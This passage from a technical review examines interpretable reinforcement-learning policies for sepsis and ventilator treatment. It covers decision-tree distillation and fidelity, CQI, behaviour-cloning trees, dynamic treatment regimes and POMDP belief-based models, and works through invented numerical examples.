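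Bastani and colleagues also proved that a policy with higher fidelity to the teacher can earn less reward than one with lower fidelity. In their example, an agent moves along a row of states, and the teacher walks left and turns off just before the end to collect the full reward. A policy that always goes left matches the teacher everywhere except at the turn, but earns nothing. A policy that always goes right disagrees with the teacher almost everywhere, but collects a slightly smaller reward at the other end. With a full reward of 30, the first policy could earn 0 and the second 29.5.

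To limit the build-up of errors in unfamiliar states, VIPER also runs the current tree and records the states it reaches. It labels each state with the action the network would have chosen, adds these examples to the data and fits a new tree. After many rounds, it keeps the best tree. The procedure comes from an older algorithm, DAgger, which does not use the weights.

In the video game Pong, a VIPER tree with 769 nodes played perfectly, while DAgger needed 7,967 nodes. Both trees are hard for a person to read, but Bastani and colleagues mainly wanted trees that a computer could check. For a toy version of Pong, they used their checker to find that a 31-node tree could miss a ball that started near the edge, and they repaired the tree by adding one question at the top. *Optimal Decision Tree Policies for Markov Decision Processes* (2023) shows that VIPER does not find the best tree of a given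 size.

### Why patient records break the method

Running the current tree is harmless in Pong, but in intensive care it would mean treating patients with an unfinished policy. Researchers who work from records therefore have only the states that followed doctors' treatment. If the tree withholds fluid at hour 0 where doctors nearly always gave it, the records contain hardly any examples of how such a patient looks at hour 4. The network can label any state, but no one can supply the states that the tree's treatment would lead to. Offline distillation therefore stops after a single round, and its fidelity measures agreement between the tree and the network in states reached under the doctors' treatment, not in those the tree would reach.

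A simulator would make further rounds possible. *A Unified Benchmark for Dynamic Medical Treatment Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains policies on fixed data and then runs them on 110 simulated patients, and ICU-Sepsis could serve as the simulator for sepsis. The tree would then learn from whatever states the simulator produced, including unrealistic ones.

VIPER's weights can be computed from the network's scores without new patients, but they are only as accurate as those scores. According to the benchmark, value learning on fixed data can give wrongly high values to poorly supported treatments. Suppose that in some state doctors always gave one of three usual doses, whose true scores range from 45 to 60, and the network gives a score of 95 to a dose nobody tried. The untried dose becomes the label, and the weight becomes 95 − 45 = 50 instead of 60 − 45 = 15. The tree-building algorithm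 then puts more than three times as much weight on reproducing the recommendation with the least evidence behind it.

Conservative Q-learning, a common remedy, trains the network to give low scores to actions that are rare in the data. This makes the labels safer but can distort the weights in a new way. The weight is calculated by subtracting the lowest score in the state, so a state may look critical only because some dose was rare there.

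### A sepsis tree with near-perfect fidelity

Lan, Yu and Charles, in *From Black Box to Bedside*, applied distillation to sepsis and presented the results at NeurIPS 2025 workshops. They trained Q-networks on MIMIC-III and copied them into shallow trees in three ways, which they call greedy, probabilistic and Q-regression and which seem to parallel the three objectives above. They also tried behaviour-cloning regularisation, which adds a penalty for departing from what the doctors did. A typical form is

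L = L_Q − λ log π(a_doctor | s)

where π is the probability the policy gives to the doctor's action and a larger λ makes the network imitate more. Agreement with clinicians rose from 0.231 to 0.906, without a loss in the policy's estimated value. The trees matched their networks with a fidelity of at least 0.998.

Agreement here should mean roughly how often the policy picks the action the clinician took, as *From Robotics to Sepsis Treatment* (2026) defines it for the same database. At 0.906, the network differs from the doctors about 1.3 times in a stay of 14 steps. This high agreement makes reckless recommendations less likely, but it also leaves little room for improvement, since a policy with an agreement of 1 is the same as current practice. Imitation can also be harmful when policies copy the withdrawal of treatment from dying patients, as *Unmasking Toxic Mimicry in Medical Offline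 Reinforcement Learning for ICU Sepsis Management* describes. One model tested in that paper lowered the vasopressor dose as lactate rose.

If both figures hold on the same states, the tree agrees with the doctors in at least 90.4% of them. It nearly copies the doctors' decisions, and the intermediate network may be unnecessary, since researchers can also fit trees directly to patient records.

It is surprising that a shallow tree can match a network almost perfectly, because a tree of depth 3, for example, can recommend at most eight of the 25 doses. Perhaps the network used only a few doses in nearly all states, or perhaps one input, such as the previous dose, almost determined the next dose. A fidelity of 0.998 is compatible with either explanation, and Lan and colleagues report neither the depth of the trees nor the fidelity for each dose in their abstract.

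### What one fidelity figure can hide

Suppose a network chooses no vasopressor in 90% of 10,000 test states. A tree with a single leaf, "no vasopressor", makes the same choice in every state and has a fidelity of 0.90. The table compares it with a hypothetical tree that has several leaves.

| Network's choice | States | Matched by one-leaf tree | Matched by larger tree |
|---|---|---|---|
| No vasopressor | 9,000 | 9,000 (100%) | 8,110 (90%) |
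| Low dose | 900 | 0 (0%) | 800 (89%) |
| High dose | 100 | 0 (0%) | 90 (90%) |
| All | 10,000 | 9,000 (90%) | 9,000 (90%) |

The overall figures are identical, but the one-leaf tree misses every decision to give a vasopressor. That tree could not reach a fidelity of 0.998, but a tree that does can still disagree with the network in 20 of 10,000 states. If the network starts a high dose in only 20 of those 10,000 states, the tree could miss them all.

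High overall accuracy can hide poor performance on one treatment. *Attention-Based Offline Reinforcement Learning and Clustering for Interpretable Sepsis Treatment* (Kumar, Saran and colleagues, 2026) reports an example, though it concerns treatment accuracy rather than how faithfully a tree copies a policy. The paper's reinforcement-learning policy chose among four treatments with 80% accuracy, but only 5% of its fluids-only choices were correct (precision 0.05), and it identified only 15% of the fluids-only cases (recall 0.15). Combining the policy with two other models raised overall accuracy only to 83%, but raised precision for fluids alone to 0.50 and recall to 0.60.

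Fidelity can vary between groups of patients as well. Balagopalan, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *The Road to Explainability is Paved with Bias*, measured how well simple models copied black-box classifiers in four datasets, one of them a set of 21,139 MIMIC records for predicting death in intensive care. Their test for the worst-served group is

Δ = max_j (F − F_j)

where F is the overall fidelity and F_j the fidelity in group j. Fidelity for disadvantaged groups was up to 21% below the average. Rebalancing the training data narrowed the gaps in some settings but did not close them.

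They compared groups by sex or race, but for a dosing tree, severity of illness matters at least as much. If fidelity is 0.60 in the sickest 5% of states and 0.99 in the other 95%, overall fidelity is still 0.97. Researchers should therefore report fidelity for each action and each band of SOFA scores, with the number of states behind each figure. They should also say when there are too few states for a useful estimate, as may happen with a rare dose among very sick patients.

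### A tree that doses and a tree that describes

In the projects described so far, the tree replaces the network. In others, the network still chooses the dose and the tree only describes that choice, so whenever the two disagree, the tree gives a false explanation. *Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (2018) points out that an explanation that is right 90% of the time is wrong 10% of the time.

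Even a tree that matches the network's choices perfectly can misrepresent how the network makes them. Low MAP and high lactate often occur together, so a tree that splits on lactate might reproduce the choices of a network that relies on MAP. The tree would then mislead a doctor about what the network will do for a patient whose lactate is high for some other reason, such as stress hormones. *How do I fool you?* (2019) argues more generally that an explanation can reach perfect fidelity through correlated features and still hide a fault in the model.

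Language models can make such descriptions more fluent. *Model-Agnostic Policy Explanations with Large Language Models* (2025) distills the policy into a decision tree and bases the language model's explanation on that tree. Kumar and colleagues instead give their language model the patient's state, the chosen treatment and retrieved medical text. One of its rationales cites low blood pressure and high lactate as the reasons for a vasopressor. These are good reasons to give one, but the prompt contains no information about how the policy made its choice, and the language model could have written the same rationale for a dose picked at random. Feature rankings, like the disputed ones for the AI Clinician, do not explain individual recommendations either.

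Gross analyzes the trained policy directly instead of copying it into a decision tree. The COOL-MC tool finds the states the policy can reach in the ICU-Sepsis model and checks whether stated properties hold there. Because there is no copy, fidelity is not an issue, but the results apply only to that model.

When the tree itself sets the dose, its splits show exactly how the dose is set, even if the tree is a poor match for the network. Fidelity then affects whether the tree has kept the network's good decisions, and a few serious mismatches may be enough to lose them. Lan and colleagues' finding about policy value applies to the regularised network, so the value of a tree copied from it needs to be estimated separately.

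## Learning a readable policy directly from records

A tree copied from a neural network keeps the network's mistakes, because all its labels come from the network. Researchers can instead fit the tree directly to patient records. Some algorithms add a split when it raises the estimated reward, others when it helps predict what doctors did, and others when it separates patients who respond differently to treatment.

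### Splitting when the estimated reward rises

Roth, Topin and colleagues (2019), in *Conservative Q-Improvement*, describe an algorithm (CQI) that learns a policy as a tree from the start. The tree begins as a single leaf, so every state gets the same action. Each leaf holds a score Q for every action, which the algorithm updates after each step with the usual backward rule. It also keeps a list of possible splits and tracks the scores that the two new leaves would have. The gain from a split is

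Gain = f × [v₁ (max Q₁ − Q) + v₂ (max Q₂ − Q)]

Here f is the share of all steps that reach the leaf, and v₁ and v₂ are the shares of those steps that would go to each side. Q₁ and Q₂ are the scores on the two sides, and Q is the leaf's current score for the action just taken, which is normally the leaf's best action. In the following invented leaf, both splits divide the patients in half.

| | Low dose | High dose |
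|---|---|---|
| Whole leaf | 50 | 48 |
| Split on lactate: low side | 60 | 40 |
| Split on lactate: high side | 40 | 56 |
| Split on age: younger side | 60 | 58 |
| Split on age: older side | 40 | 38 |

If half of all steps reach this leaf, the lactate split gains 0.5 × [0.5 × 10 + 0.5 × 6] = 4 points. The age split gains 0.5 × [0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 10] = 0. Splitting on age separates patients with good and poor prospects, but the low dose is best for both groups, so the split would only make the tree larger. Earlier algorithms would have added it because it makes the scores more accurate.

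CQI splits a leaf only if the gain exceeds a threshold. The threshold shrinks a little at every step without a split and returns to its starting value after each split. "Conservative" refers to this threshold. Unlike conservative Q-learning, CQI does not protect against actions that are rare in the data.

Roth and colleagues tested CQI on a simulated robot that had to reach a goal without hitting obstacles. Over ten runs, its trees averaged 20 nodes and a reward of −18.6, compared with 194 nodes and −75.7 for an earlier tree-learning method. When they tuned CQI for the smallest tree, it produced a seven-node tree every time, but one run in ten failed to find a good policy. The robot learned by trying actions for 500,000 steps, at first entirely at random. Matsson (2025) points out in *Interpretable Machine Learning for Modeling, Evaluating, and Refining Clinical Decision-Making* that most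 methods for learning readable policies were not designed for fixed data.

### A decision tree for ventilator settings

Lee and colleagues adapted CQI to mechanical ventilation and limited the tree's depth. They used 10,739 ventilation events from MIMIC-III, all in adults and lasting at least 24 hours, and divided up to 72 hours of each event into four-hour steps. The state has ten variables, including age, weight, heart rate and SpO2 (the percentage of haemoglobin carrying oxygen, estimated by a skin sensor).

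An eleventh variable, meant to stand in for confounders, is a score calculated from 14 other variables at the start of ventilation to predict death within 90 days. Lee and colleagues call it a propensity score, a term that normally means the probability of receiving a treatment. It predicted death only moderately well, with an area under the curve of 0.658, where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

An action combines seven levels of tidal volume, four of PEEP and seven of inspired oxygen, which makes 196 combinations. Doctors had used 184 of them. The reward is

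r = change in SpO2 − 0.75 × [tidal volume above 10] − 3 × [oxygen fraction above 0.6]

where each bracket equals 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, and tidal volume is in mL per kilogram of ideal weight. Raising SpO2 from 92 to 94 with an oxygen fraction of 0.7 therefore scores 2 − 3 = −1. Survival does not enter the reward. The limit on tidal volume is also lenient: a policy that always chose 9 would pay no penalty, although the ARDSNet trial favoured 6.

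To compare policies, Lee and colleagues built a simulator from the records. It predicts a patient's next state as a weighted average of the next states of similar patients on similar settings. They ran seven policies in it: four CQI trees, two policies from conservative Q-learning and one from behaviour cloning.

| Policy | Average rise in SpO2 per event | Steps with high tidal volume | Steps with high oxygen |
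|---|---|---|---|
| Behaviour cloning | 0.50 | 12.1% | 17.0% |
| Conservative Q-learning, no penalties | 0.56 | 2.2% | 6.6% |
| Conservative Q-learning, penalties | 0.55 | 7.1% | 17.2% |
| CQI tree, depth 3, no penalties | 1.03 | 0% | 93.4% |
| CQI tree, depth 3, penalties | 0.30 | 0% | 0% |
| CQI tree, depth 5, no penalties | 0.58 | 45.0% | 57.3% |
| CQI tree, depth 5, penalties | 0.55 | 0% | 0% |

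Lee and colleagues conclude that the tree policy outperforms behaviour cloning and is comparable to conservative Q-learning. But the depth-5 tree with penalties beats behaviour cloning by only 0.05 points, which is too small to matter to a patient even if the gain is real. The simulator's average error in predicting SpO2 was far larger, at 1.40 points per step. Random errors largely cancel over the roughly 2,100 test events, but errors that favour one policy do not. Lee and colleagues tuned the simulator to reproduce SpO2 under behaviour cloning, so it may be less accurate for policies that choose other settings. They give no confidence intervals.

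The policies differed much more in how often they chose high settings. Neither tree trained with penalties ever chose them. But conservative Q-learning chose high oxygen more often with penalties than without, although Lee and colleagues write that penalties made the policies less aggressive.

The results depended heavily on tree depth. Without penalties, the depth-3 tree chose high oxygen in 93% of steps. Lee and colleagues suggest that this inflexible model had learned the correlation between high oxygen and rising SpO2. With penalties, the depth-3 tree produced the smallest rise in SpO2 of all, and a depth-5 tree nearly doubled that rise. With at most eight leaves for 196 combinations, the depth-3 tree mostly repeated a single setting.

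### The first split at SpO2 95

Lee and colleagues, one of whom works in paediatric intensive care, also assessed whether the trees made clinical sense. For comparison, they fitted a depth-3 CART tree to the doctors' choices. It splits on the P/F ratio, which is the oxygen pressure in the blood divided by the fraction of oxygen inhaled. Patients above 220 have little or no lung injury, and the tree assigns them low oxygen, low PEEP and a tidal volume of about 7 mL per kilogram, which the researchers found sensible. They were puzzled by one leaf for sicker patients, which raises PEEP to 20 when the mean airway pressure is 18. Doctors may have used high PEEP for patients with obesity, but body mass index was not reliably available.

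The depth-3 CQI tree with penalties agreed less well with clinical knowledge. Its first split tests whether SpO2 is at least 95. According to Lee and colleagues, patients above that level appear to have no lung injury and should be getting ready to come off the ventilator. Doctors may see no reason to change the settings when SpO2 moves slightly within that range, so half of the tree is of little practical use. Lee and colleagues also describe lower oxygen targets as standard care in acute respiratory distress syndrome.

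The reward probably contributed to this split. It is given only for rises in SpO2, which cannot exceed 100%, so a patient's current SpO2 largely determines how much reward is still available. SpO2 alone is also a poor guide to lung injury. A reading of 96% is reassuring in a patient inhaling 30% oxygen but worrying in one inhaling 90%, and the P/F ratio accounts for this difference. Lee and colleagues could identify the problem from the tree, but not from the simulated results.

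### Recommending what doctors usually do

Another approach does without estimates of future reward. *Pragmatic Policy Development via Interpretable Behavior Cloning* fits a classification tree to the doctors' choices, so each leaf groups patients whom doctors treated in similar ways. The share of decisions in the leaf that went to each action estimates the behaviour policy, μ̂(a | s). The new policy keeps the k most common actions and drops the rest:

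π(a | s) = μ̂(a | s) / Z if a is among the k most common actions, and 0 otherwise

Z is the combined share of those k actions, so the new probabilities add up to 1. With k = 1, the leaf recommends its most common action. With a larger k, the doctor chooses among k options, and the probabilities serve as a guide. An outcome-guided version makes the choice itself:

π(s) = the action a among the k most common with the highest O(s, a)

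where O(s, a) is the average outcome of patients in the leaf who received a. An invented leaf with 200 decisions shows the difference.

| Action | Decisions | Share | Survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 mL fluid, no norepinephrine | 100 | 50% | 80 (80%) |
| 500 mL fluid, low-dose norepinephrine | 60 | 30% | 51 (85%) |
| No fluid, no norepinephrine | 30 | 15% | 21 (70%) |
| No fluid, high-dose norepinephrine | 10 | 5% | 9 (90%) |

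With k = 1, the policy gives fluid alone. With k = 2, it gives fluid alone with probability 0.50/0.80 = 62.5% and adds low-dose norepinephrine with probability 37.5%. The outcome-guided version with k = 2 or 3 always adds the low dose, because 85% is the best survival among the common actions. With k = 4, it would switch to the high dose based on only ten decisions. A small k prevents that, but even the difference between 80% and 85% has a standard error of about 6 points, so it could easily be due to chance.

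The most-common-action policy can improve on the doctors by removing some of their variation. In the invented cluster from the AI Clinician example, doctors gave fluid to 90% of the patients like A, whom it helped, and to 10% of the patients like B, whom it harmed. A tree fitted to their choices would very likely split on net fluid gained, because that split lowers the measure of how mixed the labels are from 0.50 to 0.18. The tree would then give fluid to all patients like A and to none like B. Survival would be 70%, up from 68% under the doctors.

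This works only if the doctors' exceptions came from mistakes or habit. If the ten patients like A who received no fluid had heart failure, their doctors were right to withhold it, and the policy would give it to such patients anyway. The majority of doctors can also be wrong, and the policy would then extend the wrong treatment to every similar patient. For the outcome-guided version, the paper warns that unmeasured confounders within a leaf may bias the policy's estimated value upwards.

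The sepsis experiment used up to 24 hours of data from each of 11,482 MIMIC-III patients and the usual 25 actions. The researchers limited the trees to a depth of nine and set the minimum leaf size at 1% to 5% of the training data. With roughly 44,000 training decisions, each leaf of a single tree would hold at least 440, whereas the AI Clinician averaged about ten records for each combination of state and action. A single tree predicted the doctors' choices nearly as well as a neural network that used the full history (area under the curve of 0.869 for the tree and 0.881 for the network).

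The final sepsis policies used three trees because doctors often continue the previous treatment, which can dominate a single tree. One tree covers the first decision, another predicts whether the treatment will change, and the last predicts the new treatment. If a change has a 30% chance and half of all changes lead to a certain dose, that dose gets a probability of 15% and the previous dose gets 70%. The researchers chose this design for its performance in rheumatoid arthritis, which they also studied. In sepsis, the three trees predicted no better than one, so they give readers more to follow without an apparent benefit. The most-common-action policy had a slightly higher estimated value than the doctors' policy, with considerable uncertainty.

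### Working backwards from the last decision

Statisticians have studied the same problem under the name dynamic treatment regimes, which are sequences of rules that adapt treatment as a patient's condition changes. Many of their methods use backward induction. They begin with the last decision, where no later treatment complicates the comparison, and find the best rule for it. They then estimate what each patient's outcome would have been under that rule and use those estimates to find the best rule for the previous decision.

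Blümlein, Persson and Feuerriegel (2022), in *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regimes Using Causal Tree Methods in Medicine*, fit a causal tree at each step. An ordinary tree groups patients with similar outcomes, while a causal tree groups patients with similar treatment effects. To limit overfitting, the algorithm chooses the splits on one part of the data and estimates the effects on another. If τ is the estimated effect of treatment at step t, the outcome passed back to the previous step is

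Y′(t−1) = Y′(t) + (d − a) τ

where a is 1 if the doctor treated the patient and d is 1 if the rule would have. In the invented cluster, fluid raises the chance of survival by 0.2 for patients like A and lowers it by 0.2 for patients like B. A patient like A who died without fluid counts as 0 + (1 − 0) × 0.2 = 0.2 instead of 0. A patient like B who died after receiving fluid also counts as 0.2. Where the doctor already followed the rule, the outcome stays the same.

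Tree-based reinforcement learning (T-RL) chooses splits by the average outcome to expect if everyone followed the tree. Nobody observes that average, so the method has to estimate it. Abebe, Poli and colleagues (2024), in *Learning Optimal Dynamic Treatment Regime from Observational Clinical Data through Reinforcement Learning*, give the estimate for a single treatment a as the average over all patients of

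[1(A = a)/π] × Y + [1 − 1(A = a)/π] × η

Here 1(A = a) is 1 for patients who received a and 0 otherwise, π is the estimated probability of receiving a given the patient's history, Y is the outcome, and η is the outcome that a separate model predicts under a. Suppose a patient had an 80% chance of getting fluid, got it and survived (Y = 1), and the model had predicted 0.7. That patient contributes 1/0.8 − 0.25 × 0.7, or about 1.08. A similar patient who got no fluid contributes the predicted 0.7. The estimate approaches the true value as the sample grows if either the treatment probabilities or the outcome model is right, a property called double robustness.

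This weighting corrects the error that the AI Clinician's method would make in the invented cluster. Raw survival is 76% with fluid and 60% without. After weighting by the probability of treatment, which depends on net fluid gained, both figures are 60%, so neither treatment is better for the cluster as a whole. Splitting on net fluid raises expected survival to 70%, so T-RL would choose that split. The tree of common actions reaches the same rule by copying what doctors usually did, whereas T-RL reaches it by comparing expected survival. If doctors had also given fluid to most patients like B, the common-action policy would still give it, while T-RL could still have found the harm. Both results require that net fluid is in the records and that it accounts for the doctors' choices.

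Grouping patients by response to treatment also helped in a sepsis model that didn't use a causal tree. *Interpretable, Data-Driven Patient Grouping for Sepsis Treatment Decision Support*, by Lin, Pachamanova and colleagues, used about 11,000 intensive-care records. It took patients with similar SOFA scores and split them into groups that responded similarly to treatment. With these groups, the error in predicting a patient's next state was 0.346, compared with 0.446 for k-means.

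Blümlein and colleagues applied their causal trees to intensive-care records and estimated from those records that following the trees would give better outcomes on average than the observed treatment. Their method handles only yes-or-no treatments, so it could recommend starting a vasopressor but could not choose among 25 dose combinations. T-RL allows more than two options, but its clinical applications are outside intensive care. Abebe and colleagues used it for diabetic kidney disease, and *Assessment of Tree-Based Statistical Learning to Estimate Optimal Personalized Treatment Decision Rules* used it for finger amputations. *Non-greedy Tree-based Learning for Estimating Global Optimal Dynamic Treatment Decision Rules* (2023) extends tree-based regimes to continuous doses, which would avoid uneven dose levels like the AI Clinician's.

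Applying these methods to every four-hour decision would also make the policy harder to read, because backward induction normally produces a separate rule for each decision. A 72-hour stay could require 18 trees, and a doctor would have to understand all of them to know the policy, even if each was short. CQI and the common-action method instead reuse the same tree or trees throughout the stay.

### Decision lists and rules beside a network

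*Interpretable Dynamic Treatment Regimes* (2016) learns decision lists instead of trees, for any number of decisions and treatments. Abebe and colleagues note that some list methods allow at most two variables per rule, which keeps the rules simple but may not suit complicated treatment strategies. Lists can also require fewer measurements. In the three-leaf example, a patient with a MAP below 65 can get a dose without a lactate measurement.

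Tao, Qin and colleagues also combine rules with neural networks in *Delphi*, a sepsis system presented at the AAAI conference in 2026. They wrote one set of if–then rules from clinical guidelines and extracted another from a trained Q-network, discarding rare patterns. A rule can partly fit a patient. For example, a patient with a MAP of 55 and a lactate of 3.8 scores 0.9 on "MAP is low" and 0.7 on "lactate is high". A rule with both conditions then fits at 0.9 × 0.7 = 0.63. Multiplying this by a learned confidence of 0.8 gives about 0.50, the rule's support for a medium dose of vasopressor.

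Delphi combines this support with the Q-network's scores to choose the dose. A doctor can read every rule and still not be able to work out the recommendation, because the network may outweigh the rules. The rules taken from the Q-network also carry over its errors. Eight intensive-care doctors rated Delphi's decisions easier to understand than those in the records (5.40 against 4.96 on a seven-point scale). Delphi gave a written explanation with each decision, so the ratings do not show that the doctors could follow how it reached the dose.

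### Direct and distilled trees compared

| Method | What the splits are meant to improve | What the recommendation depends on |
|---|---|---|
| Distilled tree | Agreement with a network, sometimes weighted by the cost of errors | The network's Q-values |
| CQI | Estimated reward under the tree | Q-values averaged within leaves |
| Most common action | Prediction of doctors' choices | Treatment frequencies |
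| Outcome-guided action | Prediction of doctors' choices | Treatment frequencies and raw outcomes |
| T-RL | Estimated average outcome under the tree | Treatment probabilities and an outcome model |

*Non-greedy Tree-based Learning for Estimating Global Optimal Dynamic Treatment Decision Rules* similarly distinguishes fitting a tree to the best treatment for each patient from searching for the tree that performs best. The choice matters when the tree is too small to give every patient the best treatment. In that case, CQI and T-RL compare the estimated results of each dose across the whole leaf, so they account for how much worse patients do when they don't get their best dose. Plain fidelity doesn't measure this, but VIPER's weights partly account for it when distilling a tree.

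Trees learned directly from records are fitted to noisier data than distilled trees. In distillation, the network gives the same answer every time for a given state, whereas a direct method must learn from whether patients lived or died. With 100 patients on each of two doses and 80% survival, the estimated difference in survival between the doses has a standard error of nearly 6 percentage points. A small difference can therefore reverse in a different sample, which also reverses the recommended dose. CQI also never removes a split, so an unlucky early choice stays in the tree. A distilled tree is more stable only while the network stays the same, since retraining the network can change the labels. Trees fitted to doctors' choices should be among the most stable, because it is easier to estimate which treatments are common than to estimate small differences in survival.

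A direct tree and a distilled tree of the same depth can express the same policies, but they differ in how much information is available during learning. A network can use all 48 variables to estimate the long-term effects of a treatment, even if the tree distilled from it will use only three. CQI has to estimate future rewards with the tree it has built so far. While that tree is a single leaf, every next state has the same estimated value, so only the immediate reward distinguishes the actions. This is tolerable when SpO2 provides a reward every four hours. A reward for survival comes only at the last step, so a dose that doctors often give shortly before death would look harmful even if it had helped.

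CQI avoids a neural network but still depends on Q-values. It chooses the action with the highest Q-value in each leaf, and with few patients per action, that value is often highest by chance. Backward induction has a related weakness, because an error in the rule for the last decision changes the outcomes used to learn the rules for all earlier decisions. The most-common-action policy avoids both problems, but it ignores outcomes, so it cannot discover a treatment that works better than the usual one.

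## Representing what the chart does not show directly

The trees described so far split on numbers in the chart, but the same numbers can come from different conditions. Low blood pressure in sepsis may mean that too little blood is circulating, which calls for fluid, or that the vessels have relaxed, which calls for a vasopressor. Nanayakkara, Clermont and colleagues (2022), in *Unifying cardiovascular modelling with deep reinforcement learning for uncertainty aware control*, describe the choice between the two treatments as an implicit diagnosis by the doctor. They model the circulation with a few equations, including

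MAP = SV × F × R / 60

SV is the stroke volume (the blood the heart ejects with each beat), F is the heart rate and R is the resistance of the vessels. The highest and lowest pressures in each beat also depend on compliance, which is how easily the arteries stretch. The equations give identical readings for the following two invented patients.

| | Relaxed vessels | Low volume |
|---|---|---|
| Stroke volume (mL) | 80 | 40 |
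| Heart's output (L/min) | 8 | 4 |
| Resistance (mmHg·s/mL) | 0.45 | 0.90 |
| Compliance (mL/mmHg) | 2 | 1 |
| Heart rate | 100 | 100 |
| Blood pressure (mmHg) | 82/42, MAP 60 | 82/42, MAP 60 |

A policy that uses only the current blood pressure and heart rate must treat two patients with the same readings alike, even if their underlying conditions differ. This problem is called partial observability. According to *An Empirical Study of Representation Learning for Reinforcement Learning in Healthcare*, most earlier work ignored it by treating the measurements as the patient's full state.

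### Beliefs about a hidden state

A partially observed MDP (POMDP) adds to an ordinary MDP the probability of each measurement in each true state of the patient. Since nobody can see the true state, the policy uses a belief, which is the probability of each state given all measurements and treatments so far. After action a and observation o, the new belief is

b′(s′) ∝ P(o | s′, a) Σₛ P(s′ | s, a) b(s)

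The sum predicts how the state may have changed, and the factor in front of it gives more weight to states in which the observation was likely. Dividing by the total makes the probabilities add up to 1.

In an invented example, a patient either responds to fluid or does not, and this stays the same throughout. About half of unstable patients respond, so the belief starts at 0.5. After a bolus, a rapid dose of fluid, pressure rises in 70% of responders and 20% of the others. If it does not rise, the belief that the patient is a responder becomes

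(0.5 × 0.3) / (0.5 × 0.3 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.15 / 0.55 ≈ 27%

A rise would have increased the belief to 78%. A second failed bolus would lower it from 27% to 12%. The following tree, also invented, splits on this belief.

```
Is MAP below 65 mmHg?
├── no:  no change in treatment
└── yes: Is the belief that the patient responds to fluid at least 40%?
         ├── yes: 500 mL fluid
         └── no:  start or raise norepinephrine
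```

A patient with a MAP of 58 first gets fluid. If the pressure does not rise, the belief that fluid will help falls to 27% and the tree switches to norepinephrine. A tree that split only on MAP would keep giving fluid. *Stochastic Shortest Path with Energy Constraints in POMDPs* (2016) fits trees like this to the beliefs and actions that occur when a computed policy runs in simulation.

A doctor can read the 40% threshold but must know the probabilities behind the belief to check it. Those probabilities also depend on what else was happening. If a nurse raised the norepinephrine dose at the same time as the bolus was given, blood pressure might rise in 90% of responders and 80% of non-responders. A rise would then move the belief only from 50% to 53%.

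If the model is correct, the belief contains everything in the patient's history that matters for the next decision. *Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* (2023) therefore describes a POMDP as an ordinary MDP whose states are beliefs. There are infinitely many possible beliefs, so researchers often limit the policy to a finite memory. This makes the problem easier to solve but may give a worse policy. The memory could be a note such as "one failed bolus", and the policy would have one rule for choosing the dose and another for updating the note. *Explainable Representation of Finite-Memory Policies for POMDPs using Decision Trees* (2024) uses trees to represent such policies.

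In the bolus example, the belief depends only on how many boluses raised the pressure and how many did not. A tree could use those two counts instead, and a doctor could check them against the chart. The counts would work less well if patients changed over time, because a recent bolus would then be stronger evidence than an older one.

### Recent values and running totals

Matsson, Stempfle and colleagues (2024), in *How Should We Represent History in Interpretable Models of Clinical Policies?*, tested how much history a readable model needs to predict doctors' choices. Two of their four tasks came from intensive care. One covered 20,932 patients with sepsis, and the other covered 7,977 patients with flare-ups of chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD). Each task had 25 possible actions. The table gives the area under the curve.

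| Model and its inputs | Sepsis | COPD |
|---|---|---|
| Tree, current measurements | 0.782 | 0.747 |
| Tree, current measurements and previous action | 0.921 | 0.960 |
| Tree, the same plus running totals | 0.923 | 0.967 |
| Tree, the same plus two earlier steps | 0.926 | 0.968 |
| Recurrent tree, full history | 0.770 | 0.819 |
| Recurrent neural network, full history | 0.957 | 0.965 |

Ignoring history hurt performance substantially, but a few simple additions recovered most of the loss. In COPD the tree then matched the recurrent network, which processes the whole history step by step, but in sepsis it still scored about 3 points lower. A simpler neural network with the same inputs as the third tree scored 0.953 in sepsis, so most of that gap seems to come from the limits of the tree rather than missing history.

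A doctor can read and verify every input to such a tree, but totals discard the order of events. Two litres of fluid and a MAP of 58 could describe a patient who never responded to fluid, or one who responded and then began to bleed. Matsson and colleagues suggest adding changes in important measurements over time but did not test this. Their scores measure only how well a model predicts doctors' choices, and much of the accuracy comes from the previous dose, which is a problematic shortcut.

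### A few hidden states

In a hidden Markov model, the patient moves between a few hidden states, each with its own typical measurements. Researchers usually fit the model to predict the measurements and then compute a policy from it. Because there are only a few states, they may capture variation in the measurements that doesn't matter for treatment and miss variation that does.

Futoma, Hughes and Doshi-Velez (2020), in *POPCORN*, demonstrate this with a standard puzzle in which an agent must avoid the door that hides a tiger. The agent receives a noisy clue about the tiger and a clearer signal that is irrelevant. When they fitted a two-state model for prediction alone, it described the data best but produced a poor policy. Their method, POPCORN, instead maximises

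L(θ) + λ V(π_θ)

L is the log-probability of the recorded measurements, V is the estimated value of the policy computed from the model, and a larger λ gives more weight to the policy.

The researchers tested POPCORN on 10,142 MIMIC-III stays with at least three low MAP readings in the first 72 hours. The model had five hidden states and nine measurements, with hourly decisions among 20 combinations of fluid and vasopressor doses. The reward was highest when the next MAP was 65 or above. Missing measurements did not count towards the fit, so the researchers did not have to fill them in.

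The model fitted for prediction alone learned five states with very similar MAP distributions, so its policy would recommend similar treatment for most patients. The model fitted for value alone separated the states, but its errors in forecasting MAP were several orders of magnitude larger than those of the prediction-only model. POPCORN's policy had a higher estimated value than the prediction-only policy, and its forecasts remained reasonable. Futoma and colleagues conclude that such a policy may be on par with doctors' treatment or slightly better, but this is an estimate from patient records, and their model assumes no unmeasured confounders.

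A clinician can plot the typical MAP, lactate or urine output for each state and judge whether the states make sense. Checking a belief is much harder than in the bolus example, because the model has 500 transition probabilities (20 actions × 5 × 5 states), plus 900 averages and 900 variances for the measurements. The policy then computes the dose from weighted sums of the five state probabilities. A tree fitted to those probabilities would make this last step readable, but the belief would still be hard to verify.

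### A tree with a learned memory

*POETREE* (Pace, Chan and van der Schaar, 2022) builds the memory into the tree. Each leaf predicts the doctor's action and the next measurements, and outputs a list of numbers that summarises the patient's history. The tree uses this list as an input at the next step, so the same measurements can lead to different actions in patients with different histories. POETREE is trained to imitate doctors' decisions rather than improve on them.

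POETREE predicted antibiotic prescriptions in 4,222 MIMIC-III patients from eight measurements, with an area under the curve of 0.68. A tree without history scored 0.50, no better than chance, and a neural network with memory scored 0.67. Five British clinicians rated how well they could understand each model's decisions, giving POETREE 8.3 out of 10, the tree without history 9.3 and the neural network 0.3.

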